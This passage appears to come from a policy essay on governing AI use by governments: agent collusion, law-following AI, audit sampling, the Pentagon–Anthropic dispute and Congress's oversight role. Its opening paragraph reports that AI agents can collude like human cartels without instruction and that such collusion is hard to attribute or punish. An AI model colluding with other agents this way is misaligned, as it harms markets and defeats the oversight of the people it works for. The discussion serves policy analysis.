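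AI agents may also collude without instructions from their owners. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) notes evidence that agents can develop strategies similar to those of human cartels, and considers how to adapt the methods that societies use against human collusion, including penalties, leniency for those who confess, audits and better market rules. Some of these methods may work badly on AI agents, because investigators may be unable to tell which agent started the collusion, and a company could replace a banned agent with a slightly modified copy. Rules that forbid harmful collusion but still allow useful cooperation are also hard to write.

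### Limits on powerful adopters

Some institutions may already be adopting AI too fast for the bodies that oversee them to keep up. Forethought's 2026 proposals focus on the military, intelligence, surveillance and law enforcement, where governments have powers that nobody else has. One traditional check on these powers is that leaders need many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people may refuse. Forethought cites the South Korean commanders who refused orders during the country's 2024 constitutional crisis.

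Suppose an unlawful order needs 100 people, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of refusing and warning the public. The chance that nobody refuses is

0.98^100

or about 13 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the order needs only five people, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. Better alignment doesn't solve this by itself, because a system that faithfully obeys its user will also obey a user who is staging a coup. One proposal in response is "law-following AI", which would train systems used in government to obey the law as well as their instructions, although somebody would still have to decide which laws and how a system should interpret them.

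Forethought also wants Congress to limit how much autonomous force one person can command, and to require several people to authorise some uses of it. Only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons in the United States, and the department could withdraw it. Forethought would update surveillance rules written before anyone could analyse so much data, including those that let agencies get personal information from data brokers. It would also have agencies log their use of AI, protect whistleblowers who speak to Congress about secret programmes, and give GAO more capacity to audit national security systems.

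Logs are useful only if somebody can search them. Suppose a police force's AI makes 100,000 decisions a month and auditors read 500 chosen at random. The auditors will almost certainly find some unlawful decisions if 1 per cent are unlawful, but if an official has used the system against ten political opponents, they have about a 95 per cent chance of missing all ten. An AI system that reads every entry could do better, which is one reason Forethought wants overseers to have good AI as well as legal access.

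The main objection is that limits could leave democracies weaker than foreign rivals. Forethought accepts that some of its rules may slow adoption and prefers safeguards that barely reduce capability. How much a rule weakens national defence depends heavily on where it applies. Requiring two people to approve each shot could be disastrous against incoming missiles, but would do little harm for armed drones over the country's own cities. Fast adoption also carries a risk. Vaintrob warns that rivals may see American adoption as a threat and hurry to automate their own forces.

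### Who can impose the limits

Anthropic tried to limit the Pentagon's use of its model by contract. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could keep treating the company as a supply-chain risk. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks the department considered authorised under its contract. A California judge, however, found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, and in August ordered the administration to lift its ban for federal agencies.

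A supplier may therefore refuse to sell for some purposes, but the Pentagon can buy from another supplier, and has done so. Limits set by companies will work only if nearly all the leading suppliers insist on the same ones. Suppliers also have trouble checking how governments use their models, because contracts often forbid them to keep any data. Such limits also raise a democratic objection, because voters don't choose the executives who would set them.

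Congress has a better claim to set the rules. Forethought saw an opportunity in the annual defence bill, which Congress passes even in years when it passes little else. In 2026, a Senate committee approved a version with rules on AI and autonomous weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* also called for strong safeguards in the bill. The committee vote was 18 to 9, but in July a motion to begin debate in the full Senate, which needed 60 votes, failed with 50 in favour and 46 against, according to Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends*.

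The Senate blocked the bill for reasons that had little to do with AI. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* explains that Democrats were protesting against the war with Iran. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers and the defence committees from 3 January 2027. This should give Congress more reason to check a Republican president.

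Passing a law may not be enough. According to War on the Rocks, the administration has refused to follow some of Congress's recent directions on defence and denies that Congress has the authority to impose certain limits. If the administration ignored a law, Congress would have to withhold money, investigate or, in the extreme case, impeach. Congress would need to know what the Pentagon's systems are doing to take any of these steps, so rules that require records may be worth passing before rules that forbid particular uses.

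### Which institutions should adopt faster

Forethought wants legislatures and courts to use more AI, as well as more rules for the executive. It suggests training for lawmakers and judges, tools built for their work, fellowships that bring in technical experts, and a revival of the Office of Technology Assessment, which once advised Congress on technology. The executive seems to be well ahead of the bodies that check it in adopting AI, judging by GAO's short list of AI uses.

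Auditors and police differ in who suffers from a mistake. If an auditor's AI wrongly flags a payment, an agency has to explain the payment and a person can check the explanation, but if a police system wrongly identifies a suspect, someone may spend a night in a cell. Slow adoption by auditors mostly protects the agencies they should be checking, whereas slow adoption by the police can protect the public. It therefore makes sense to require tests, records and a working overseer before AI helps choose a target for bodies that use force or watch people. Oversight bodies can start sooner with systems that only read and report.

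But few institutions do only one kind of work. Vaintrob's 2025 list of agencies that should adopt AI faster included the State Department and CISA, but also DOGE, which soon led many employees to associate AI with job cuts. A court checks the government and also sends people to prison. It could quickly adopt a tool that finds contradictions in the prosecution's evidence, but should be much slower to adopt one that recommends sentences. A police force could use AI this year to search its files for leads on a missing child, and wait for independent tests before using it to decide whom to arrest.
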